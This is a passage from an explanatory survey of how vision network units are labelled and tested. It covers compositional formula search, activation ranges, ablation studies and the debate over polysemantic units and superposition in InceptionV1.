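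The split is useful because when a pixel has only one label, that label determines which formulas the pixel fits. A pixel labelled only "water", for example, fits "water OR blue" and "water AND NOT blue", but not "water AND blue". The program can therefore work out *I*₁ and *E*₁ exactly from the counts for single concepts. For pixels with several labels, it can calculate only upper and lower limits. The exact values and the limits together give the highest and lowest IoU that a partial formula could reach with further concepts. If the highest value for one partial formula is below the lowest value for another, the program drops the first without examining its extensions.

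With the Broden labels, this took about 96 minutes per unit of a ResNet-18, roughly as long as the original beam search, which covers only a tiny part of the possible formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin then checked how often beam search had missed the best formula of up to three concepts:

| Network | Units for which beam search missed the best formula | Average IoU for these units, beam search | Average IoU for these units, best formula |
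|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Some of these misses are ties. In 27% of the DenseNet cases and 17% of the ResNet cases, both formulas had the same IoU and differed only in how they connected the concepts.

Formulas with similar scores can still differ in meaning. For one unit, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. The first suggests that, among sinks, the unit responds only to white ones, and the second that it responds to sinks of any colour. A formula can also include a condition that can't be checked against the images. "(Ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" seems to mean that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the collection has no such pictures.

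The search missed some of the best formulas, but finding them raised the average IoU by only 0.002 to 0.004, so a poor search doesn't explain the low scores. These units don't match any combination of up to three Broden concepts well.

### From the strongest responses to the weakest

The formulas so far describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's values. La Rosa and colleagues clustered all of a unit's non-zero values into five ranges and searched for the best three-concept formula for each. The last column of the table gives the share of units whose formula was of the kind they had found in untrained networks.

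| Range in ResNet-18 | Average IoU | Share of active pixels that fit the formula | Formula as in untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

The weakest range has the highest IoU, but its formulas are the least informative. If a unit is active on 30% of the pixels at random and three colours cover half of all pixels, the expected IoU is 0.23. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that units don't recognise anything specific in this range. In a DenseNet-161 layer whose values can be negative, such formulas were most common in the middle range, around zero, and rare at both ends, so strongly negative values were about as specific as strongly positive ones.

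From the weakest range to the strongest, the formulas often became more specific. Weaker responses matched general things such as buildings and sky, while stronger ones matched particular objects. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. La Rosa and colleagues noticed that the weaker activity often surrounded the object that the stronger activity marked. Enlarging the activation map could produce some of this by itself. Interpolation surrounds every strong value with a ring of intermediate ones, and the ring will overlap with whatever is next to the object, even if the unit doesn't respond to it.

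Other units matched unrelated concepts in different ranges. Unit 368, for example, matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and found that only about 15% had related concepts in all five ranges. The other 85% or so were polysemantic by this standard, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found in the top 0.5% alone. Much of the increase may come from judging five formulas per unit instead of one. If each formula had an independent 31% chance of containing something unrelated, 84% of units would have at least one such formula. La Rosa and colleagues caution that these judgements are subjective.

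The strongest range covers more than the top 0.5% of activations, yet its formulas fit slightly better, with an average IoU of 0.09 compared with 0.08 for the top 0.5%. Labels from Network Dissection are therefore not an artifact of that exact cut-off. But even a correct label for a unit's strongest responses leaves out much of what the unit contributes, because the network also uses the weaker responses. Masking the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of the network's predictions, while masking one of the five ranges changed between 9.7% and 13.8%, with the smallest effect for the weakest range.

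La Rosa and colleagues believe that units recognise different concepts at different levels of activation. As further evidence, they note that lowering the threshold produces more colour labels and fewer object labels, even though colours and objects cover similar areas on average. This is weaker evidence than the masking test, because colours appear in far more images than objects do, and a lower threshold favours concepts that cover more of the collection.

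### Masks for any list of words

The scores might also be low because the masks don't cover the right concepts. To fill such gaps, La Rosa and Gilpin used the open-vocabulary masks described earlier, which a segmentation network makes for any list of words. They compared these with human-drawn masks and with masks from a closed-vocabulary network, which can mark only the categories it was trained on. They again divided each unit's responses into five ranges and described each range with a formula of up to three concepts.

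They report three main scores: IoU, activation coverage (pixel precision) and detection accuracy (pixel recall). The last formula in the water example has an activation coverage of 33/50 (66%) and a detection accuracy of 33/80 (41%).

For the strongest range, the averages were:

| Network | Source of masks | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, scenes | Human | 0.070 | 18.3% | 13.7% |
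| | Closed vocabulary | 0.065 | 21.3% | 10.9% |
| | Open vocabulary | 0.079 | 21.4% | 13.9% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | Human (ADE images) | 0.052 | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| | Closed vocabulary | 0.029 | 67.4% | 3.3% |
| | Open vocabulary | 0.077 | 18.8% | 13.1% |

For the scene network, the three kinds of mask gave almost the same results, with average IoUs within 0.01 of each other in the four weaker ranges. The formulas from human and open-vocabulary masks share only 56% of their concepts in the strongest range but 86% in the weakest, where they mostly list the same common things.

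A single score can mislead, as the bird network illustrates. The closed-vocabulary network could mark birds but not their species, so many of its formulas contained only general terms such as "bird" or "animal". Two thirds of the units' strongest activity fell on areas that fit their formulas, but it covered only 3.3% of those areas.

La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate how many of the concepts in a formula appeared in the active areas, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). A concept counted even if it appeared in only some of the areas. The open-vocabulary formulas scored 3.53 for the scene network and 3.32 for the bird network, so even by this lenient standard, people found that some concepts didn't fit. The raters gave the bird network's formulas a much higher score, 4.30, for naming things that matter in telling species apart.

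A unit can be relevant to the task without detecting a class, and the scores are evidence against class detection by a typical unit. In both networks, about four fifths of the strongest activity falls outside the best formula, even though the formula can combine three concepts. Activation coverage is a more reliable guide here than detection accuracy, which counts a pixel as missed if the unit's response falls in the next range down. Coarse activation maps and errors in the masks do lower activation coverage, particularly for bird species, which are hard for a segmentation network to tell apart. But the vocabulary for the bird network included species as well as colours, shapes and parts, so a unit that detected a single species could have had that species as its label and scored far higher than the average of 0.077.

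## Removing units to see what the network loses

A label, even a ten-concept formula, describes what a unit responds to but doesn't show whether the network relies on those responses. To find out, researchers switch the unit off, which is called ablation, and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. They usually do this by setting every value in the unit's activation map to zero for every image, without retraining the network.

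Ablating a unit changes nothing for an image on which the unit's output is already zero. Ablating a unit that responds to few images can therefore change the network's answers only for those images, even if the network relies on it heavily for them. Much of a dispute that began in 2018 is about this limitation.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether class-selective units matter more than other units. They used a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They measured selectivity with the class-conditional mean activation index, which compares a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for all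 other classes. They removed each unit and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose.

In the digit network, a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units did less damage than removing unselective ones. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

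The negative correlation can mislead because it pools all the layers. Selectivity rises with depth, and removing units does more damage in early layers, so pooling alone would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. The later layers matter most here because they contain most of the object-matching units.

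Other experiments in the study supported the same conclusion. As units were removed, networks trained on shuffled labels, which they can only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Of 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. Batch normalization made networks more robust to removals and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying such units, or generating the images that excite them most, may be misleading.

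They added that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the result might not hold for features. This caveat is important for scene networks, where a lamp unit that responds in bedrooms, offices and hotel lobbies has low class selectivity, however well it detects lamps.

### One class in hundreds

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with AlexNet and ResNet-18, and also measured how much accuracy fell for each class. One conv5 unit in an AlexNet trained on Places365 responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms.

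With equally many test images per class, the overall drop is the average of the class drops. Three imaginary units in a network with 365 classes show what follows from this:

| Unit | Classes damaged | Loss in each | Overall loss | Loss in the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 1 | 50 points | 0.14 points | 50 points |
| Intermediate | 20 | 10 points | 0.55 points | 10 points |
| Unselective | 365 | 1 point | 1.00 point | 1 point |

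The unselective unit is the most important if units are ranked by how much overall accuracy falls when they are removed, and selectivity appears to make a unit less useful. But the order reverses if they are ranked by the loss in the worst-affected class. Removing the real bed unit lowered accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms by a combined 38 points. Averaged over all 365 classes, that is 0.10 points, about half of the overall drop.

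Removing any one unit in the AlexNet's convolutional layers lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. But for more than half of the conv5 units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, for waterfalls. With 365 classes, some would drop by chance alone. If removing a unit changed whether the network classified a random 5% of images correctly, half of them for the worse, the worst class would typically lose about 5 points with the 200 test images per class used here. Drops above 10 points are therefore unlikely to be chance. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 test images in each, the same calculation gives about 10 points, so only larger drops would be good evidence that a unit matters to a class.

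Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, but they found that it reduced accuracy more on the worst-hit class. A higher IoU with a concept also predicted a larger loss on that class, though less strongly. The two studies' measurements are therefore consistent, but the studies differ on what counts as importance. The overall result was partly predictable, because setting a unit to zero can't affect images on which it is already inactive. However, later layers could have ignored the bed unit even on pictures of bedrooms, so the class losses were not predictable.

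Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on the conv5 units of three AlexNets and tested it on the 512 units of two others. It picked the right class for 198 units (38.7%) when given each unit's IoUs with all of Broden's concepts, and for 195 when given the unit's selectivity for each class. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right for one or two units. A unit's responses clearly help predict which class depends on it most, but the predictions were wrong for most units.

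They also tested whether arbitrary directions in the layer matter as much to a class as single units do. After they randomly rotated the layer, removing one of the new directions did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a unit. When they trained the network with dropout on conv5, accuracy fell by 2 points, single units became much less important to any class, and fewer units matched a concept. The network had apparently spread the information across the layer, so a convolutional network need not depend on single units.

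Removing several units has a larger effect than removing one. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

### Removing 20 units, or all but 20

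In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied the same idea to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, trained on Places365. For each class, they removed each unit in turn and ranked the units by how much accuracy for that class fell on the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on validation images. Using separate images prevents a unit from counting as important merely because of chance fluctuations in the validation images.

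They report two kinds of accuracy. Single-class accuracy is the balanced accuracy for telling one class from all the others, so chance is 50%. All-class accuracy is the share of images for which the network picks the right one of 365 classes, and chance is 0.27%. For ski resorts, the results were:

| Units removed | Single-class accuracy | All-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
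| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for ski resorts had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its single-class accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

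This is strong evidence that the network depends on a small part of the layer for each class. But the 20 units that matter for ski resorts also affect other classes. Removing them lowered accuracy across all 365 classes by 0.7 points. Ski resorts can account for at most 0.27 of those points, even if the network went from recognising every picture of one to recognising none, so more than half of the net loss must have come from other classes.

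The balanced accuracy of 77.7% with only 20 units kept is also less impressive than it sounds, because balanced accuracy can be high even when precision is very low. A recall of 65.4% and a false-positive rate of 10% would give this score, but with one ski resort in every 365 images, precision would be below 2%. The 20 units evidently carry enough information to separate ski resorts from a typical other scene, but the network may need many of the other 492 units to separate ski resorts from all other scenes.

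Bau and colleagues also counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. The average was about three of the 365 classes. Units important to many classes tended to have higher IoUs than those important to one class or none. The best-matching units in this network thus seem to detect things, such as snow or trees, that help identify many kinds of scene. This agrees with the 2014 explanation that objects form a distributed code for scenes, and it may be why IoU was the weaker predictor of damage to a single class in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

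The link doesn't prove that matching a concept well makes a unit useful, because how common the concept is could influence both numbers. Trees appear in more kinds of scene than airplanes do, and the IoU a unit can reach depends on how many pixels its concept covers.

In another experiment, they kept all the units and altered the images, too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network give a chosen wrong answer. When the network classified an altered image of a ski resort as a bedroom, the snow, mountain, house and tree units responded less, and units for beds, sofas and people's heads responded in places where there were none. Over 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original class and the new one. This supports the ablation results, although a program that searches for the smallest change that alters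 the answer will naturally act on the most influential units.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what a finished network loses without a unit. It can't show whether the network needed to learn such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α · (average class selectivity of the units).

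They calculated selectivity with the same index as in 2018 and averaged it within each convolutional layer, then across layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

| ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training (α = 0) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| Penalty (α = −1) | 0.22 | 53.60% |
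| Stronger penalty (α = −3) | 0.12 | No significant difference from normal training |

A moderate penalty improved accuracy by two points, and the network could lose two thirds of its selectivity without becoming less accurate. Accuracy suffered only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 and lost about two points when it fell by a factor of 20. A VGG-16-like network lost half a point when selectivity fell by a factor of five. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was about 25%.

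The experiment shows convincingly that networks can classify well without class-selective units, but most units weren't very selective to begin with. An index of 0.35 means that a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most is about twice its average for the other classes, and 0.22 means that it is about 1.6 times as high. The penalty also applies only to selectivity for labelled classes. It would have little effect on a wheel unit that responds equally to 30 kinds of vehicle, because such a unit has a low index.

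A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of them. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where object units are most common. The most selective combinations in those layers were about equally selective under every penalty, so penalised networks still had combinations strongly selective for one class, even though their individual units were less selective.

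Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the importance of selective units depends on the layer and the stage of training. They divided a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet into four groups of layers and removed units, starting with the most selective. This did less damage than removing units at random in the first three groups but more in the last, as one would expect if the final layers use selective units to classify images. This differs from the 2018 result for later layers, perhaps because removing many units at once reveals a dependence that removing single units does not.

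In the first three groups of layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and then fell. Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in these groups only. Penalising it from the start made networks clearly less accurate, but penalising it from the second pass onwards reduced accuracy only slightly. The selective units that remain in early and middle layers may therefore be left over from a phase in which the network needed them. The researchers did not test whether the network needs the selective units in the last group.

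### Zero is also a signal

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of setting a unit to zero: deletion, in which later layers lose the unit's information about the image, and spoofing, in which the replacement value gives them false information. If a snow unit is set to zero on a picture of a ski slope, later layers receive the same signal from it as they would for a picture without snow, while other units still respond to skis and pines. This combination may never have occurred in training, and some of the network's errors may come from the contradiction rather than from the missing information.

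To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component in a small language model, this did only 11% as much damage as setting the output to zero, so most of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing. The figure may not apply to convolutional units, which often output zero in normal operation. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, replacing a unit's output with its average did more harm than setting it to zero. Still, the 17.4 points that the ski resort class lost when four units were removed are probably an overestimate of how much the network relied on their information.

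### Units that stand in for each other

Redundancy has the opposite effect and makes units look less important than they are. If either of two lamp units is enough to recognise a lamp shop, removing one does no harm, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. This is a realistic concern because the Places network studied in 2014 had six lamp units and 15 building units. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites experiments in which removing two units together often did more damage than the two single removals combined. According to Leavitt and Morcos, the same study found no benefit of selectivity when it removed single units, but found one when it removed many in succession.

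*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) removed 2,720 channels, one at a time, from networks classifying CIFAR-100 images, and calculated how well other channels in the same layer could reproduce each one's output. Among channels with similar amounts of information about the classes, this replaceability weakly predicted the effect of removal (a correlation of 0.22). The amount of information did not predict the effect (−0.004). The fact that removing a unit does little damage is therefore poor evidence that the unit carries nothing useful, which weakens the case that Morcos and colleagues made against selective units in their 2018 study.

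The same difficulty arises with directions found by sparse autoencoders. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected directions in an aircraft classifier, one at a time. This slightly lowered the score of the correct class but never changed the predicted class. Suppressing random directions did not lower the score.

The size of a weight does not reliably show how important it is. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) set individual weights to zero and found that the largest 10% overlapped by at most about 25% with the weights whose removal did the most damage, compared with 10% expected by chance. For whole units, however, Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the absolute weights predicted both overall damage and damage to the worst-hit class.

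### Damage to a class the unit doesn't represent

If removing a unit lowers accuracy on a class, the network used that unit for the class, but the drop doesn't show what the unit represents. Removing a unit that responded only to bedspreads could lower accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels as much as removing a bed unit.

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without labels. They then used a separate set of pictures to find units that responded significantly more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to other things. They set all the face units to zero and tested the network's recognition of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For the ten classes most impaired, the share of images with the correct label among the network's five best guesses fell by 53.2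 percentage points. Removing the scene units instead raised that share by 2.4 points for the same classes. Removing random groups of the same size did not produce this pattern.

The groups clearly have different functions, even though the network was trained without labels. But several of the classes that lost the most accuracy without the face units were dog breeds, along with things often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Someone who saw only this list might conclude that the face units detect dogs. Removing the word units impaired recognition of insects. Classes that activated a group more strongly in the intact network tended to lose more accuracy when Prince and colleagues removed it, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and change in accuracy. This correlation would be expected whether the face units respond to faces or to some arrangement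 of features that human and dog faces share.

A unit can matter to a class without responding to it, for example by lowering the score of a competing class. If a unit that responds to rails lowers the score for "bus", removing it may cause the network to mistake trains for buses, which would reduce its accuracy on trains. Bau and colleagues found that units important to a class were mostly more active for that class, so this is probably not the usual case in their network.

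*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) tries to connect a channel's influence with a particular part of the object. It reconstructs an image from each channel and measures how much of the reconstruction is concentrated in a chosen region, here the tail of a Birman cat. Removing the channels most concentrated on the tail affected the network's predictions more than removing the least concentrated ones, and the ranking from this single picture also worked for other pictures of the breed. The influential channels are therefore less likely to depend on the background, but they could still be responding to the tail's long fur, dark colour or curved outline.

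## Tracing what feeds a unit that responds to unrelated things

A unit's incoming weights can help show which feature of an object it responds to, because all of its input passes through them. If we know what the earlier units respond to, we can work out which combinations would activate the unit, even combinations that appear in none of the images that activate it most.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took this approach to InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, after thousands of hours studying individual units. They call a set of units and the weights connecting them a "circuit".

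### From windows and wheels to a car

Two connected units in neighbouring layers share a small grid of weights, for example 5 × 5, with one weight for each relative position. If *a*ₖ is the activation map of earlier unit *k* and *w*ₖ is its grid, the later unit's value at position (*i*, *j*) is

y(*i*, *j*) = max(0, *b* + Σₖ Σ *w*ₖ(*u*, *v*) · *a*ₖ(*i* + *u*, *j* + *v*)),

where the inner sum runs over all positions (*u*, *v*) in the grid and *b* is a constant. A positive weight at the top of the grid means that activity of the earlier unit there raises the later unit's value, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. InceptionV1 often compresses a layer in an intermediate step first. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of both steps to get a single grid, which is an approximation because it skips one of the places where the network turns negative values into zero.

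One unit in mixed4c, a layer in the later half of the network, responds to cars. Its circuit links it to units for windows, car bodies and wheels in the layer before. Windows activate it at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom. Suppose that both weights are 1 in these places and −1 in the opposite ones, and ignore the car body:

| Picture | From windows | From wheels | Unit's value |
|---|---|---|---|
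| Car | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Car upside down | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row of tyres on the ground | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the images that activate a unit most strongly show cars on roads, the unit could equally be detecting cars, wheels or asphalt. A researcher can use the weights feeding into the unit to distinguish between these, and to predict its response to pictures that hardly any collection contains, such as upside-down cars. The researcher can also edit the weights and check whether the unit's behaviour changes as expected.

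The bus in the last row is a problem because buses, vans and trams also have windows above wheels, so a unit that worked exactly like this could have high recall for cars and low precision. A circuit describes how a unit's value is computed, but not how often a high value coincides with a car. Olah and colleagues report neither recall nor precision for the car unit. They define a meaningful feature as one that genuinely responds to some property people can describe, even if the response is noisy or imperfect, and "windows above wheels" is such a property. They also remark that the dispute lacks clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that correlates strongly with an object.

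*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) raises two further objections. First, a circuit of three earlier units leaves out all the other connections into the car unit, and the layer before has 512 units. Someone would have to show that the car unit still responds to the same images when only those three connections remain. Second, the explanation assumes that the labels "wheel" and "window" are correct. If the wheel unit responds to any dark circle, the explanation of the car unit will also be wrong, and explaining the wheel unit requires going back another layer.

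Olah and colleagues make a much more complete case for units that respond to curves, in an earlier layer called mixed3b. Each unit responds to curved lines in one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. They list seven kinds of evidence: generated images, photographs, artificial drawings of curves, rotated photographs, the incoming weights, the later units that use the curve units, and a version of the circuit whose weights they set by hand. The handmade circuit behaved much like the original, but they didn't understand the role of many small weights in the original, and they don't rule out that something else occasionally activates these units. They also saw curve units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they describe their evidence that different networks learn the same features as anecdotal.

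For objects, the most detailed example is a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. It has separate units for left-facing and right-facing heads, and the two pathways inhibit each other. A later unit combines the two pathways and responds to heads facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have relied on eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. Deleting the right-facing one makes the network misclassify animals that face right, which confirms that later layers rely on it.

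This is some of the best evidence against the view that hidden units respond only to textures that accompany an object. A patch of fur lacks the arrangement these units require. But wolves and foxes have eyes, fur and snouts in much the same arrangement as dogs, so the circuit doesn't show how precisely the unit separates dogs from other animals.

### A car signal among dog units

The car unit in mixed4c has strong connections to several units in the next layer that seem mainly to respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues had expected it to feed another car unit, and they took these connections as evidence that the mixing of cars with something else was not accidental. They called the phenomenon superposition. The hypothesis is that a network can store more features than it has units by spreading a feature over units that mostly respond to other things. Geometrically, a layer of *n* units can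 have only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

Imagine four units that each respond to one kind of dog, and suppose that a car activates all four at half strength. A later unit can recover "car" by adding the four values and subtracting 1.5:

| Picture | Values of the four units | Sum | Later "car" unit |
|---|---|---|---|
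| Dog of the first kind | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Two kinds of dog in the same place | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The four units now hold five features. The arrangement fails when two kinds of dog appear in the same place, because the later unit then wrongly signals a car. A network can therefore use superposition only for features that rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues suggest that cars and dogs rarely do, and that sharing units leaves room for more important tasks.

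If networks do this often, labelling units one at a time would produce serious errors. Someone who looked at the top images would call all four units dog detectors and conclude that the layer contains nothing about cars. The dog labels themselves would also be misleading, since some of the units' weaker responses would have nothing to do with dogs.

The best-known polysemantic unit in InceptionV1 is number 55 in the layer mixed4e. It responds to the faces of cats, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. Olah and colleagues concluded that these have nothing in common, because images generated to activate the unit contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. *What are polysemantic neurons* explains that if the unit responded to a shared property such as sleekness, snakes and ferrets should also activate it. The same source reports that researchers who ran such tests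 found that only cats and cars activated the unit.

Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to understand. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships that no one can consider separately.

Superposition would produce polysemantic units, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that the two are different. A polysemantic unit doesn't prove that the network has more features than units. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features to represent, and a cat gives the values (1, 0.5) and a car (0.5, 1). Both units respond to both things, but a later layer can still recover each feature exactly.

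### The same units, six years later

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew much of this interpretation in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the InceptionV1 examples were misread and that most units in well-designed networks are understandable as they are.

The argument about the car circuit is that no later part of the network uses the supposed hidden signal. In the example above, no later unit would add up the four values to recover "car", so the network wouldn't be using the dog units to store cars. Cammarata adds that the researchers never found another circuit of this kind, and knows of no other published example.

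According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, Cammarata's team removed connections and traced which inputs influenced the "dog" units. The team concluded that the units respond to things that face the camera and are symmetrical, as both dogs and cars often are in photographs. Earlier generated images showed dogs because ImageNet has far more pictures of dogs than of cars, which biased the image-making program towards dogs. According to the article, the car signal continues from these units to later circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata's claim that nothing uses the hidden signal is consistent with this only if the later units use the information that something is facing forwards, rather than extracting "car" from the combination.

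The cat-and-car unit gets a similar explanation. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article about the essay, reports that Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The 雷峰网 article lists other things that activate it, including flames, the pointed faces of foxes and a fireboat's water jets. Round shapes lower its value.

This contradicts the earlier reports that only cats and cars activate the unit. Foxes and flames are the kind of additional examples that the sleekness test requires, so the new explanation has evidence that the old one lacked. But "V shape" is a broad description that also fits rooftops, folded collars and many other things in photographs. A proper test would count how many of these fail to activate the unit and how many of the images that do activate it contain no V.

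Under either explanation, the unit doesn't detect a single object class. Olah and colleagues said in 2020 that it responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now says it responds to a shape that some classes have more often than others, which is very close to what Gale and colleagues concluded about AlexNet's monarch unit. The same goes for units that respond to anything facing forwards. The new interpretation makes these units easier to understand but worse candidates for object detectors.

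### Retraining InceptionV1

As further evidence, Cammarata trained a version of InceptionV1 with the same size and training data as the original, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in the original's last layer, whereas Cammarata reports that 99–100% of last-layer units in the new version are "easily interpretable". The 雷峰网 article names ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, as an example of a modern architecture with this result.

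Cammarata's team also adjusted the program that generates images for a unit so that it follows the activations of real photographs more closely, which is also an aim of VITAL. The team examined what lowers a unit's value as well as what raises it. With these new tools, many more units in the original InceptionV1 became interpretable too, according to the article. Better tools therefore account for some of the improvement from almost none to 99%, and better networks account for the rest.

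The figure of 99–100% is the share of units that a person can make sense of, and it comes without a precision or recall. It's closer to the share of units with a clear theme in the 2014 study than to the result of a classification test. Other results also make it hard to say that newer networks are generally easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that people could predict the responses of units in newer networks no better than those of units in GoogLeNet, and a later automatic measure gave lower scores to networks that classify images more accurately. Picking which of two photographs a unit responds to more strongly is a different skill from describing the unit, and these studies weren't limited to the last layer. Still, Cammarata's view that better networks are easier to interpret needs to account for these results.

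The experiments with network size bear more directly on object classes. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size. Smaller networks had coarser units, such as one that responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had several units that each responded to some of those kinds. Superposition instead predicts that a small network would combine cars with unrelated things.

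A unit that responds to cars in general could detect them very well and still fail a test against ImageNet's labels, which divide cars into about ten classes. A larger network with a separate unit for convertibles would score much better on the same test. Whether researchers find class detectors may depend on how many units a network has and how finely the labels divide objects. The experiment suggests this but can't establish it without counts of hits and false alarms.

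In a more extreme test, described in the 雷峰网 article, Cammarata reduced mixed3b from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no connections that bypass this layer, so all information had to pass through the ten units. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten separate curve units, and two others responded to round things.

This is evidence that a lack of space doesn't automatically lead to superposition. But mixed3b is an early layer, and curves and round shapes appear in nearly every photograph. Superposition works only for features that rarely occur together, so we would expect little of it there even if it were common among objects in later layers. A network with so little room may also have left out rare features instead of storing them in combination with others.

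Cammarata's alternative explanation for units that respond to seemingly unrelated things is recursive generalization, in which a unit's responses branch out during training from one thing to related things. A unit might respond first to fields of yellow rapeseed, then also to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Each step makes sense, but rapeseed and broccoli look like an arbitrary pair to someone who sees only the result. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed its least understandable units, their responses had spread to related things in this way.

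The explanation is plausible but flexible, because a long enough chain of similarities can connect almost any two things. Researchers can properly test it only by predicting the next branch before they see it, or by showing that a unit went through the intermediate steps in order during training. Zhou and colleagues recorded units changing labels, such as one that matched "road" before "car", which is at least consistent with the explanation.

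### What "one main job" means

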